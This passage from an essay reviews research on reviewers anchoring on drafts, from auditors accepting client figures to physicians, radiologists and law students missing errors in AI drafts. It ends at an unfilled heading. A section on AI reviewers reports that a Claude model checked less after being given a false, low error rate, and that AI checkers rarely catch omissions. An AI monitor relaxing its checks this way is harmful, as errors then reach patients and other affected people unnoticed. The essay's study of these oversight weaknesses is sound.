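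Even the auditors who had estimated first were not very suspicious in the end. On a scale from 1 (materially misstated) to 10 (reasonably stated), their final ratings of the client's gross profit averaged 5.1, although more than half of them had identified the error. The other auditors' ratings averaged 6.2.

Pike and his co-authors doubt that firms could simply forbid auditors to look at current figures before making an estimate. They also cite earlier experiments in which instructions, accountability and experience failed to remove the bias.

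### Trusting a weak test that agrees with the client

The client's figure can also affect how much auditors trust their own test. Glover, Prawitt and Wilks (2004), in *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?*, asked 67 audit seniors to check a bank's interest income with a crude calculation, the year's average loans multiplied by the average interest rate. A misstatement of $525,000 would have been material. The calculation differed from the bank's figure by $146,200 for some auditors and by $792,300 for the others.

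The calculation was equally crude in both versions, so it deserved the same trust in both. On a scale from 1 to 7, the auditors rated the strength of its evidence at 3.9 when its result was close to the bank's figure and 2.9 when it wasn't.

All the auditors then did a finer calculation, by quarter and by type of loan, which indicated a material misstatement. When they rated the crude test again, the two groups gave it almost the same score, 2.7 and 2.8. This suggests that the auditors who had got the answer they expected knew enough to recognise a weak test but had not thought about its weaknesses.

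The auditors may have marked the crude test down only because it had just misled them. To check this, Glover and colleagues gave similar auditors a version in which the finer calculation confirmed the bank's figure. These auditors also lowered their rating, from 3.7 to 3.1, about half the fall in the main experiment. Surprise may therefore explain part of the larger drop, but probably not all of it.

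An auditor could defend the higher rating. Companies' records are usually right, so a test that agrees with them is more likely to be a good test. But an auditor who reasons this way has used the client's figure to judge the test, so the test's result is no longer independent evidence about that figure.

Workload probably matters too. When Glover and his co-authors asked 68 other auditors which result they would rather get, 56 preferred to find no significant difference, mainly because it meant less work. Economic models of checking predict this preference when the reviewer bears the burden of investigating.

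In a second experiment, with 84 seniors and 90 auditing students, the researchers tested a remedy. They asked half the participants to list at least one weakness of the crude calculation before doing it. This lowered the seniors' average rating from 4.1 to 3.3, but the students' ratings hardly changed (2.9 and 2.8). The prompt seems to work by reminding people of something they already know, so it may do little for an inexperienced reviewer. Even the seniors' lower rating was above the 2.7 and 2.8 that other seniors gave after doing a better test. The experiment measured trust in the test, and a more sceptical auditor may still miss the error.

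### Management chooses the alternatives

Some figures in a company's accounts are estimates of amounts nobody knows yet, such as the eventual cost of a lawsuit. Auditors are supposed to evaluate whether management has considered alternative assumptions for these estimates, so management has a chance to choose which alternatives the auditor sees.

In *The effect of partition dependence on assessing accounting estimates*, Wolfe, Fitzgerald and Newton (2017) asked practising auditors to estimate the costs of a fire at a fictional company. All the auditors knew the full range of possible costs. Some saw company estimates bunched around management's preferred total, and others saw estimates spread more evenly over the range. According to *Outside auditors should be wary of information provided by management, study shows* (Mccune, 2017), those who saw the bunched estimates were more than twice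 as likely to approve management's preferred figure.

"Partition dependence" means that people's judgments depend on how someone else has divided up the possibilities. Suppose the fire could cost anything from $1 million to $9 million, and management wants to report $2 million. It could show the auditor alternatives of $1 million, $1.5 million, $2 million, $2.5 million and $9 million, or alternatives of $1 million, $3 million, $5 million, $7 million and $9 million. An auditor who gave every alternative equal weight would expect a cost of $3.2 million from the bunched list and $5 million from the even one. Every figure on both lists is possible, so an auditor who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

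In another experiment, Wolfe and colleagues asked auditors to rate the risk that poor controls would lead to misstated accounts. When the choices were low and high, 37% chose low, but when the researchers added "moderate", only 13% did. This is weaker evidence of bias, because an auditor who thinks the risk is moderate has to pick low or high when those are the only choices.

A client's reputation can also make selective evidence more persuasive. In *The Impact of Prior Estimate Accuracy and Evidence Strength on Auditors' Scrutiny*, a recent working paper, Bhattacharjee, Moreno and Wright asked 63 senior auditors to help value an investment with no market price. The valuation depended on a discount rate, which converts future income into a value today. A lower rate gives a higher value. Management wanted 11% and offered three comparison companies as support. The most similar company used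 14.5%, a less similar one 10.5%, and the least similar 9%.

Some of the auditors learned that management's past valuations of other investments had been accurate, and the rest learned that those valuations had needed large corrections. Auditors told of the accurate record chose an average rate of 12.4%, and the others averaged 14.0%. This difference raised the average gain on the investment from $3.7 million to $6.7 million. Ten audit partners who considered the investment without knowing the client's history all chose at least 14%.

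It is reasonable to check an accurate client less closely, and Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that a sensible reviewer will. But a good record does not make a poor comparison company any more similar to the investment. Auditors who had heard that the client had a good record still rated the worst comparison as more reasonable than other auditors did, at 3.45 out of 7 against 2.30. All ten partners said the client's history would not change their view of the comparison companies, but they said this after committing to their ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore have not shown that partners would resist the influence of a client's good reputation in ordinary work.

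### When an auditor's own estimate helps

According to Mccune, Newton advises auditors to ask for the information behind management's estimates and to create their own cost scenarios. The PCAOB also believes that independent estimates probably reduce management's influence. In a 2019 notice, the SEC, the US securities regulator, acknowledged the risk that auditors will anchor on management's estimates.

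Fitzgerald, Wolfe and colleagues (2020), in *Can Auditor-Developed Independent Estimates Reduce Management's Biasing Influence?*, found that auditors who made their own estimate after management had tried to influence them were less susceptible to its tactic, but those who made their estimate beforehand were still susceptible. The researchers attribute this to recency, the tendency to give the most weight to whatever comes last. In a further experiment, where auditors made no estimate of their own, they gave more weight to what they saw first.

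This seems to contradict the manufacturing experiment, in which auditors did much better if they made an estimate before seeing the client's figure. The results may differ because those auditors had audit evidence to examine after they saw the figure, and it pointed to a specific error. When the amount is uncertain, there may be no such evidence, and management's opinion may be the last thing the auditor considers. An auditor could try to get both benefits by writing down an estimate before seeing management's and working through the evidence again afterwards.

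### When management classifies the problem first

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the managers of American public companies to assess their own financial controls, which are procedures for preventing or catching errors in the accounts. At larger companies, the auditor then gives a separate opinion on the controls. If managers find a problem, they also decide how serious it is. The company has to disclose any problem in the most serious category, a material weakness, which means that a significant error could get into the accounts without anyone catching it in time.

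Auditors often learn management's answer before judging the same problem, which gives management a first-mover advantage. Earley, Hoffman and Joe found in *Reducing Management's Influence on Auditors' Judgments* (2008) that knowing management's classification influenced how auditors classified a control problem. Pike and his co-authors cite the experiment as evidence that restructuring a task can help by directing auditors' attention from the answer they have seen to the relevant information.

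Proposing figures first probably also gives the client a practical advantage, because an auditor who disagrees has to prepare reasons and argue with the client, while one who agrees only has to record the agreement.

Rice (2011) examined real companies that had control weaknesses while their accounts were misstated. Only 32.4% of them reported a material weakness during that period. Most of the companies and their auditors reported that the controls were effective. The auditors may have deferred to management, or both sides may have failed to notice the weakness. The figures cannot show how many auditors would have reached a different conclusion if they had judged the controls before management did.

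Some auditors resist management's influence. Kaplan, O'Donnell and Arel (2008), in *The Influence of Auditor Experience on the Persuasiveness of Information Provided by Management*, gave audit seniors an objective benchmark for a company's controls and, in some cases, a more favourable assessment from management. Seniors who were fairly new to the rank rated the controls more favourably after seeing management's assessment, but those with more experience as seniors did not. The researchers conclude that auditors learn with experience to recognise when managers are trying to persuade them.

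This conflicts with the earlier finding that experience does not prevent anchoring. The results of the discount-rate experiment were also unchanged after the researchers controlled for experience. Perhaps experienced auditors resist when they can tell that management is giving an opinion. A balance in the accounts or a list of comparison companies may look more neutral, even though management calculated or chose it.

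If so, this kind of experience may offer little protection against errors in a draft from someone with no motive to mislead. *Does Emphasizing Management Bias Decrease Auditors' Sensitivity to Measurement Imprecision?* describes an experiment in which participants stood in for auditors. Stressing the danger of management bias made them less vigilant when managers had relatively weak incentives to bias their reports. An auditor who has learned to look for self-interest might also be less vigilant with a schedule prepared by software, although its figures could still be wrong.

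An auditor's scepticism can also vary from one task to the next. Brown (2013), in *The Role of Behavioral Mind-Sets on Auditors' Professional Skepticism*, had 83 experienced auditors argue for or against routine scheduling arrangements in a planning meeting, then showed them management's explanation of a control problem. Those who had argued for the arrangements found the explanation more adequate and judged the risk lower, even though the meeting had nothing to do with the control problem. The effect was weaker when the problem was more serious.

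### Checking an estimate piece by piece

For *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015) interviewed 24 very experienced auditors about how they audit estimates. They found that auditors tend to accept management's model as the starting point and check its inputs piece by piece instead of questioning the estimate as a whole.

An auditor who checks each assumption separately can miss bias in the overall valuation. Suppose a company values a business by dividing its yearly cash flow by the discount rate minus the growth rate. A neutral forecast has sales of $100 million, a cash margin of 10%, a discount rate of 10% and growth of 2%, which gives a value of $125 million. Management uses sales of $105 million, a margin of 11%, a discount rate of 9.5% and growth of 2.5%. An auditor might find each of these assumptions acceptable, but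 together they give a value of $165 million, 32% higher. If the differences were honest mistakes, some would probably lower the value and partly offset the others. The auditor has to look at all four together to notice that each one favours management.

Auditors who verify an estimate piece by piece are like a judge who looks up every citation in a proposed order. This method is good at finding false statements but poor at finding a slanted selection of defensible ones. Griffith and colleagues attribute the habit to institutional pressures on auditors, so telling individual auditors to be more sceptical may not change it much. Their interviews are good evidence of how auditors check estimates, but they cannot show how often auditors accept an unreasonable one.

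Bringing in a specialist may not give auditors an independent view of the whole estimate. Griffith (2014), in *The Role of Valuation Specialists in Auditing Complex Estimates*, interviewed 28 auditors who had worked extensively with valuation specialists and found that auditors tend to make the specialists' work fit the audit team's view. If that view comes from management's model, the specialist's doubts may not affect the final judgment.

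Auditors may also discount evidence against management's assumptions when they do find it. *Improving Auditors' Consideration of Evidence Contradicting Management's Estimate Assumptions* (Austin, Hammersley and Ricci, 2019) attributes this to an initial preference for supporting management's accounting, which affects how auditors interpret what they read. Auditors encouraged to take a more balanced focus were less likely to dismiss such evidence. In a related experiment, reported in *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates* (Griffith, Hammersley and colleagues, 2015), a deliberative mindset helped auditors identify unreasonable estimates.

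### From a short task to a real audit

Researchers have found this influence with several kinds of account over about four decades, including outside the United States. *Anchoring and adjustment effects on audit judgments* reports anchoring among Swiss auditors, though in simple tasks and with a small sample. These findings support the conclusion that a client's figures often pull auditors' judgments towards them. The strength of the effect in real audits is much less certain.

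Some features of the experiments probably exaggerate the influence of the client's figures. The auditors worked alone on a company they had never seen, whereas a real audit team may have known the client for years and can ask for more documents. In a real audit, a manager also reviews the senior's work, but the manager usually starts from the senior's written conclusion, so this review is also a check of someone else's draft.

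Other features probably make the effect look too small. In the manufacturing case, everyone was told to investigate, and the correct explanation was on the list. In a real audit, seniors who had seen the client's figure might not have investigated at all, because their estimates were only $0.8 million away from it on average. There was also no time limit in the experiment, and Pike and his co-authors suspect that under time pressure the auditors who estimated first would have behaved more like the others.

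The experiment cannot show how many errors go undetected in real audits, because every participant examined a balance that was wrong. If 2 in every 100 real balances contained an error like this one and the results applied exactly to real audits, seeing the client's figure first would lead auditors to accept an innocent explanation for about one more error per 100 balances.

The researchers also did not test how auditors would treat a correct balance. The independent estimates averaged about $0.9 million below the true figure, so auditors who estimated first might also have investigated a balance that was correct. Estimating first could still be worth this extra work.

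Some evidence comes from real audits. In 2000, a panel that examined audit files found that when auditors used analytical procedures as their main test, the procedures were too weak in about 20% of cases. Glover and his co-authors point out that the firms had their normal review processes in place, so review had not removed the problem. The 20% figure describes the quality of the tests, and many of the accounts may have been correct.

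*Archival Evidence on Bias in Auditors' Assessment of Client Risk*, a paper presented in 2016, looks for anchoring in records of real audits. After controlling for clients' actual risk, it finds that auditors acted more cautiously with clients that appeared riskier by comparison. This suggests that anchoring also occurs when auditors have real clients and reputations to protect, but the paper does not test whether auditors accept a client's figures.

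## Experiments with AI drafts: how often reviewers catch the errors

The auditors in these experiments knew that a company's managers had prepared the figures and wanted them accepted. Doctors and lawyers who review AI drafts work with a different kind of drafter, and some lessons about human drafters apply to AI better than others do.

### How an AI drafter differs from a human one

A judge who reads a prosecutor's proposed order can guess which side it favours. An AI system usually has no known interest in the outcome, so its reviewer has no known bias to discount, as Milgrom and Roberts's sceptical reader would.

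The reviewer also has less reason to fear a deliberate slant from an AI, but its mistakes can still lean one way. *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's draft replies to cancer patients with replies that doctors wrote themselves. The drafts were less likely to tell patients to come in for an examination.

Mistakes in an AI draft are also less likely to be found later, because usually no opponent reads it. Shahid had a reason to look up the citations in the order against her, but a patient who gets wrong advice may never suspect the mistake.

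An AI also can't be held personally liable. The Georgia Supreme Court could suspend Leslie for her false citations, but when an AI writes the draft, only people can be penalized, above all the person who signed it. This should encourage the signer to check the draft if errors are likely to be traced back to them.

When a person writes the draft, careless writing can warn the reviewer, as the misspelled name in the Medina file should have done. AI text is fluent whether or not it is accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

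Overload matters more with AI drafts, because a model can write thousands in the time a lawyer needs for one. Mistakes can also recur wherever people use the same model. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that checked a function with a planted bug in its interpolation method. In all five runs, it objected to an assumption about sorting, missed the bug and judged the code correct. A missed error does more harm when it is repeated, but back-checks also become more valuable, because finding a mistake in one draft can lead to its correction in many others.

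Anchoring doesn't depend on the drafter's motives, so the experiments with auditors probably apply to AI drafts with little change.

### Twenty physicians and four faulty replies

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025, Biro and colleagues measured how often physicians miss errors in AI drafts. Twenty primary-care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and only one physician corrected all four.

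Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors in four drafts. One misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Only five of the 20 physicians addressed this last error.

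Each error got past 13 to 15 physicians, according to epocrates. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unchanged, so at least four others edited each one and still left the error in. This is direct evidence that a reviewer can revise a draft without checking it, which the *Payne* order only suggested.

Afterwards, 18 of the 20 physicians said they trusted the drafts, and 15 said the drafts were safe to use. Only one of the 20 had caught every error, so at least 14 of those 15 had sent a patient a faulty reply.

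The simulation's biggest weakness is that nobody answered the same messages without a draft. A physician writing from scratch would be unlikely to give the out-of-date vaccine advice unless they believed it, but some might have missed the blood clot or the diabetic child even without a draft. The two-thirds miss rate among reviewers of AI drafts therefore can't show how many misses the drafts caused.

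The sample was also small. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true miss rate among similar physicians could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The researchers chose the four errors, and other errors might be much easier or harder to spot.

Physicians could do better or worse at work than in the experiment. They would have real patients to worry about, and they could ignore the draft altogether, as staff at a New York health system did with most of theirs, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). But they would be busier and would probably see fewer errors. Four of the 18 drafts in the experiment were faulty (22%), and Biro and colleagues suspect that the 14 sound drafts were already enough to make the physicians less vigilant.

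### Whose assessment ends up in the reply

An earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, from 2023, suggests why a draft's mistakes survive. At a Boston hospital, six radiation oncologists each wrote their own answers to 26 messages from fictional cancer patients, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they considered them fit to send.

The oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The researchers sorted the content into ten categories, such as self-care advice or instructions to seek urgent help, and found that the edited replies closely resembled the drafts and differed clearly from the replies the oncologists wrote unaided. The oncologists also agreed more with one another when editing drafts: their agreement score rose from 0.10 to 0.52, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

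Chen and colleagues conclude that the oncologists may have adopted the model's assessment instead of using it to phrase their own. The oncologists may also have kept the long drafts' advice because it was useful, even though busy doctors usually leave it out. The large increase in length explains some of the resemblance. It explains less well why the drafts told patients to come in for an examination less often, since a doctor who thought a visit necessary could have added that instruction in a sentence.

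In 11 of 156 assessments, the oncologists judged that the draft could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and in one assessment that it could cause death. Most of these drafts misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the problem was. The experiment did not measure how many of the dangerous drafts the oncologists corrected. It also used a 2023 model, so the rate of dangerous drafts is weak evidence about current models. The influence of a draft on the person editing it is less likely to have changed.

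### Right and wrong suggestions

AI assistance can make reviewers more accurate when it is right and less accurate when it is wrong, so an average over both cases can hide the harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggested rating was correct for the first ten, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

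Those figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulation with 223 health professionals that did include an unaided baseline. Correct AI advice made an accurate diagnosis far more likely, and incorrect advice pushed accuracy below the baseline. But a suggested rating is much shorter than a draft report and gives the reader no reasoning to check.

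Suppose a reviewer working alone gets 80% of cases right, and that AI help raises this to 90% when the AI is right and lowers it to 40% when it is wrong. The help improves overall accuracy as long as the AI is wrong in fewer than one case in five. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, overall accuracy rises to 87.5%, but patients whose cases it gets wrong are three times as likely to receive a wrong answer as they would have been without the help.

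### Drafts of radiology reports

In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), one qualified radiologist and two trainees reported on 20 chest CT scans. For half of their reports, they started from a full draft that GPT-4 had adapted from the original report, with one to three deliberate errors in half the cases. For the others, they worked without AI, starting from the standard template, which describes every organ as normal.

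| | AI draft | Standard template |
|---|---|---|
| Finished reports | 30 | 29 |
| Median time per report | 435 seconds | 573 seconds |
| Clinically significant errors per report | 0.27 | 0.38 |

The time saving was statistically significant, but the difference in errors, about eight against 11, was not. With so few errors, the study could easily have missed a real harm or a real benefit. Acosta and colleagues did not report how many of the seeded errors survived. But about 15 of the AI-assisted reports must have started from a faulty draft, so unless many of the seeded errors were trivial, the readers corrected a good share of them.

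Two features of the experiment favoured the AI drafts. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, true or false, which made invented findings easier to notice than missing ones. The template was also a kind of draft, and it suited sick patients badly because any abnormality the reader failed to add stayed in the report as "normal". The experiment therefore had no condition in which readers started from a blank page. Four of the seven authors worked part-time for a company that develops radiology AI.

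Other studies have found that AI drafts help. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* compared junior radiologists who edited AI drafts with others who wrote their own reports on the same patients. The reports based on AI drafts scored 4.36 for quality, compared with 4.12 for the others, and agreed slightly more with expert opinion. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review, describes another study in which AI-written preliminary reports cut the reading time for a chest X-ray from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds and raised the share of widened mediastinums (an enlarged space between the lungs) that radiologists detected from 84.3% to 90.8%. The review notes that the study's corresponding author worked for the developer. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang,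 Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) found a 15.5% gain in efficiency and no change in accuracy with AI drafts in live patient care.

These averages cover all drafts, good and bad, so reviewers could still be missing many of the bad ones. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists could accept, change or reject suggested text as they wrote. Average writing time fell by about 8%, which could be chance, but by up to 27% for radiologists who accepted most of the suggestions. The radiologists who saved the most time may also have checked the least, but report quality stayed about the same, so their high acceptance may have been justified.

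Radiologists seem to find many more errors when finding them is their only task. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists logged errors in reports that researchers had seeded with known errors. They logged an average of 2.7 errors per report when three or four had been seeded, 4.2 when five to seven had been, and hardly any when none had been. If nearly all the logged errors were seeded ones, the radiologists missed between 10% and 40%. The physicians who answered patients missed two-thirds. Their task and the errors were different, but they also had to produce a reply, and nobody had asked them to look for errors.

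### Court files with and without AI advice

When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can give the plaintiff a default judgment after checking the paperwork. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in 6% of debt-collection cases, so court staff usually review the debt collector's documents without a defendant to challenge them. They spend about four minutes on each case, and the documents average 55 pages per case.

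Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller judgment, and 32% needed amendments before judgment. The court had rejected none of the more than 90 requests in their sample on the grounds they checked, although six had defects that required rejection.

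The researchers then trained 66 law students to review such cases and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant based on OpenAI's gpt-4.1. For each of seven legal requirements, the assistant recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied", explained why, and quoted the passages it relied on. Students with the assistant got about 94% of the requirements right and took 37 seconds on each, compared with about 88% and 49 seconds for students without it.

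The published detection rates imply the following numbers of missed defects. The two remaining requirements had no defects to find.

| Requirement | Defects | Missed without AI | Missed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date proved and within the time limit | 32 | 3 | 1 |
| Debtor's address proved | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Amount requested no higher than in the complaint | 18 | 7 | 1 |
| Balance of the debt proved | 14 | 3 | 2 |
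| Ownership of the debt proved | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 89 | 22 (25%) | 14 (16%) |

Six of the eight extra catches came from one requirement, and Worledge and colleagues warn that there were too few defects to support firm conclusions about any of them. Most of the gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms. Students with the assistant wrongly rejected about half as many sound requirements as students without it, which matters to a creditor with a valid claim.

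The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but across the requirements they also accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that students without AI had judged correctly. On average, students using the assistant were about one percentage point more accurate than the assistant alone, and they were slightly less accurate on the amount requested. This is a small benefit if courts want human review mainly to catch the AI's errors, although the students were new to the work and an experienced court attorney might improve accuracy more.

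The students had up to ten minutes per case, more than real reviewers would have, and a checklist that the court does not normally use. The software also counted unfinished requirements as satisfied, so some of the unaided students' misses may have happened because they worked slowly. Students used the assistant for only one session, which was too short for their trust in it to grow or fade. The researchers are planning a year-long study with the court.

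The assistant gave advice on separate points and did not draft a ruling, so the students had more left to decide than a judge who is given a proposed order. The form of the help seems to matter. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut working time by 30% without a measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries alone saved no time and did not improve the work. Unlike highlighting, which sends readers to the original text, a summary gives them another text to trust or check. The first randomised field trial with working judges tested AI risk scores, not drafted rulings, according to *Man and machine* (2026).

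### Code that reviewers believe an AI wrote

Knowing that a machine wrote a draft could make reviewers more careful or more trusting. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) separated this effect from the quality of the draft. The researchers asked 32 software professionals to review four Python files while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People had written all the code before AI coding tools became common, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage carried the label for only some participants.

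Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code. The length of their eye movements hardly changed, which suggests they read no more thoroughly. Twenty of the 32 said they judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria, and others said they paid more attention to things like whether the logic was correct.

Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not measure how many the participants found, and they told participants that nobody would assess their performance. They cite earlier research in which programmers who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs, so the label may have helped participants find the faults. But participants may have spent the extra time reading the label itself, which included the supposed prompt.

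Readers of other kinds of text also seem wary of AI authorship. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) recounts how German researchers gave evaluators identical academic texts, and the evaluators preferred those labeled as human-written, even when the label was false. This seems at odds with the physicians who trusted AI drafts and missed their errors, but people can dislike AI writing in general and still accept a particular draft that saves them work.

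### Invented content and omissions

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that physicians in the simulation caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, between a quarter and a third of each. So the simulation does not support the expectation that omissions, which leave nothing on the page to check, are harder to catch. But there were only two errors of each kind, and the patient's own message contained the warning signs that the drafts did not address. Reviewers would find it harder to notice the absence of a fact recorded somewhere else.

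Fox and colleagues also collected human detection rates from other studies. Two physicians who judged whether clinical notes contained a false statement were right 81% and 69% of the time. Twelve radiologists looking for missing words in reports caught 62% on average, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. Clinicians who compared AI summaries with the source documents found about 50% of the omissions. These rates come from different tasks, so they cannot be ranked, but they suggest that reviewers miss many omissions even when looking for them.

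The 50% figure probably overstates how often reviewers catch errors. It comes from *CARE* (2026), a study of medical summaries in which three clinicians highlighted about 33 items per review, so they may have caught some errors by chance. Even when software pointed out invented content, the clinicians removed or rewrote only 56% of the invented sentences.

Reviewers do much better in some settings. Human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of research on automated clinical notes. Clinicians who were at the consultation may remember what the note should contain, whereas a judge reading a lawyer's citations or a doctor reading an unfamiliar record has no such memory to rely on.

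Estimates of how common omissions are differ widely. They made up between 54% and 86% of the errors in published audits of AI-written clinical notes but only 23% in *One note in three* (2026), which attributes much of the disagreement to differences in how auditors count. Human authors also leave things out, so a person would not always have avoided an omission found in an AI draft. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* records a large comparison of chest X-ray reports in which evaluators found missed abnormalities in 18.5% of assessments of AI reports and 17.8% of assessments of radiologists' reports.

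Invented content can also be less harmful than it sounds. The radiologists in *RadMatch* judged 71% of the invented findings clinically insignificant, although the researchers had intended them all to be significant.

### When the reviewer is also an AI

Offices that cannot read every draft increasingly use a second AI system to check the first one's work, but these systems are weak at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues gave AI reviewers pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error, and counted how often the reviewer scored the faulty note lower. The eight versions they tested did so 79% to 94% of the time when the error was false or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where guessing would achieve 50%.

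The pattern is similar for research papers. In Litvak (2026), *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, AI systems looked for 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system with a high score may also have raised many groundless objections.

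AI reviewers also check less when they believe the drafter is reliable. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed drafts by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Under its instructions, looking up a fact counted as a loss of three minutes and missing an error as a loss of ten hours, so checking every line was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. When the researchers told the reviewer that the error rate was 3%, although it was actually 30%, the reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups per draft than when it knew the true rate.

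Checking less would have been sensible if the error rate had really been 3%, so the reviewer's mistake was to believe that figure. The mistake was serious because the reviewer caught fewer faulty drafts when it looked up less. In a related test, it caught all of them with nine lookups, 48% with three, 32% with one and none without any.

The same research suggests why natural errors are becoming harder to study. In one experiment, the smaller model made no errors in any of its 120 drafts, so the researchers had none to analyse.

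## AI drafts in daily use: what records of real reviewers show

Records of ordinary work show what reviewers do with AI drafts when the patients, claimants and customers are real. An observer can usually use these records to calculate an adoption rate, but hardly ever a miss rate, because nobody has a list of the errors in the drafts.

### Replies to patients

From October 2023 to August 2024, researchers followed more than 55,000 patient messages at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system whose software drafted replies automatically. Staff could start from the draft or write their own reply. When the software offered a draft, they chose "Start with Draft" 19.4% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*.

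Clinical staff could have accepted each AI draft with a click, but four times out of five they didn't, which is good evidence that people do not approve everything a machine gives them. Harris County's judges, by contrast, hardly ever changed a prosecutor's draft. But a judge who rejects a draft may have to write a hundred findings, while a clinician only has to write a short message. Staff also had little to gain by accepting, since the median reply took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds without.

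Even that gain may not be real. If using a draft saves 24 seconds and staff use about one in five, the saving disappears once they spend an average of six seconds looking at each draft they don't use. NYU Tandon reports that time spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often cancelled out the benefit. The comparison is also rough because staff chose when to use a draft, and may have used them mostly for simple messages.

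Low use does not show that staff carefully checked the drafts they did use. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 drafts are wrong and staff use 194 of the 1,000. If they choose without noticing errors, they will use about ten wrong drafts. If they then miss errors as often as the physicians in the simulation did, six or seven of those will reach patients. The number could be close to zero if staff avoid the wrong drafts, but the log would show 194 drafts used in either case.

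Staff preferred drafts that were shorter, more readable and more informative. Physicians leaned towards concise, neutral text, and support staff towards a warmer tone. These preferences are only partly reassuring, because a more informative draft may well be better, but brevity and warmth don't show whether the medical advice is right. The drafts may also have had more influence than the log shows, because staff who read a draft and then wrote their own reply are recorded as not having used it, even though the draft may have anchored what they wrote.

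Other hospitals have had similar results. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, which followed 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health, access to drafts was associated with more time spent reading messages, no change in the time spent replying, and significantly longer replies. Physicians probably spent the extra time reading the drafts, which suggests that they were not sending them unread. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that clinicians in real-world pilots used few drafts and nearly always had to edit them. However, the physician simulation showed that editing is only weak evidence of checking.

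A 2026 Dartmouth study tried to measure how much editing AI drafts need. The researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary-care physicians at a large rural health system, and built a tool that compares AI replies with doctors' real ones. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, the AI replies were often too long, failed to ask follow-up questions, or included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid-reflux drug complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require changes to her diet. The physician deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant.

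That physician plainly thought about the patient and not just the draft. But the researchers measured how much the AI's text differed from the doctor's, not how many errors it contained. Their measure counts harmless differences in style as something to edit, and it treats the doctor's reply as correct. They have not yet measured how long doctors spend editing. Tim Burdick, a family physician on the team, guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit only when doctors have to change less than 30% of the text, and says that changing 75% may take longer than writing from scratch.

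Doctors' low use of AI drafts may be temporary. When the Dartmouth team trained models on a mixture of physicians' and AI replies, the models' drafts needed 26% less editing. Doctors will probably use more drafts as the drafts improve, and Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that they will then check each one less.

### Insurance claims, benefits and police reports

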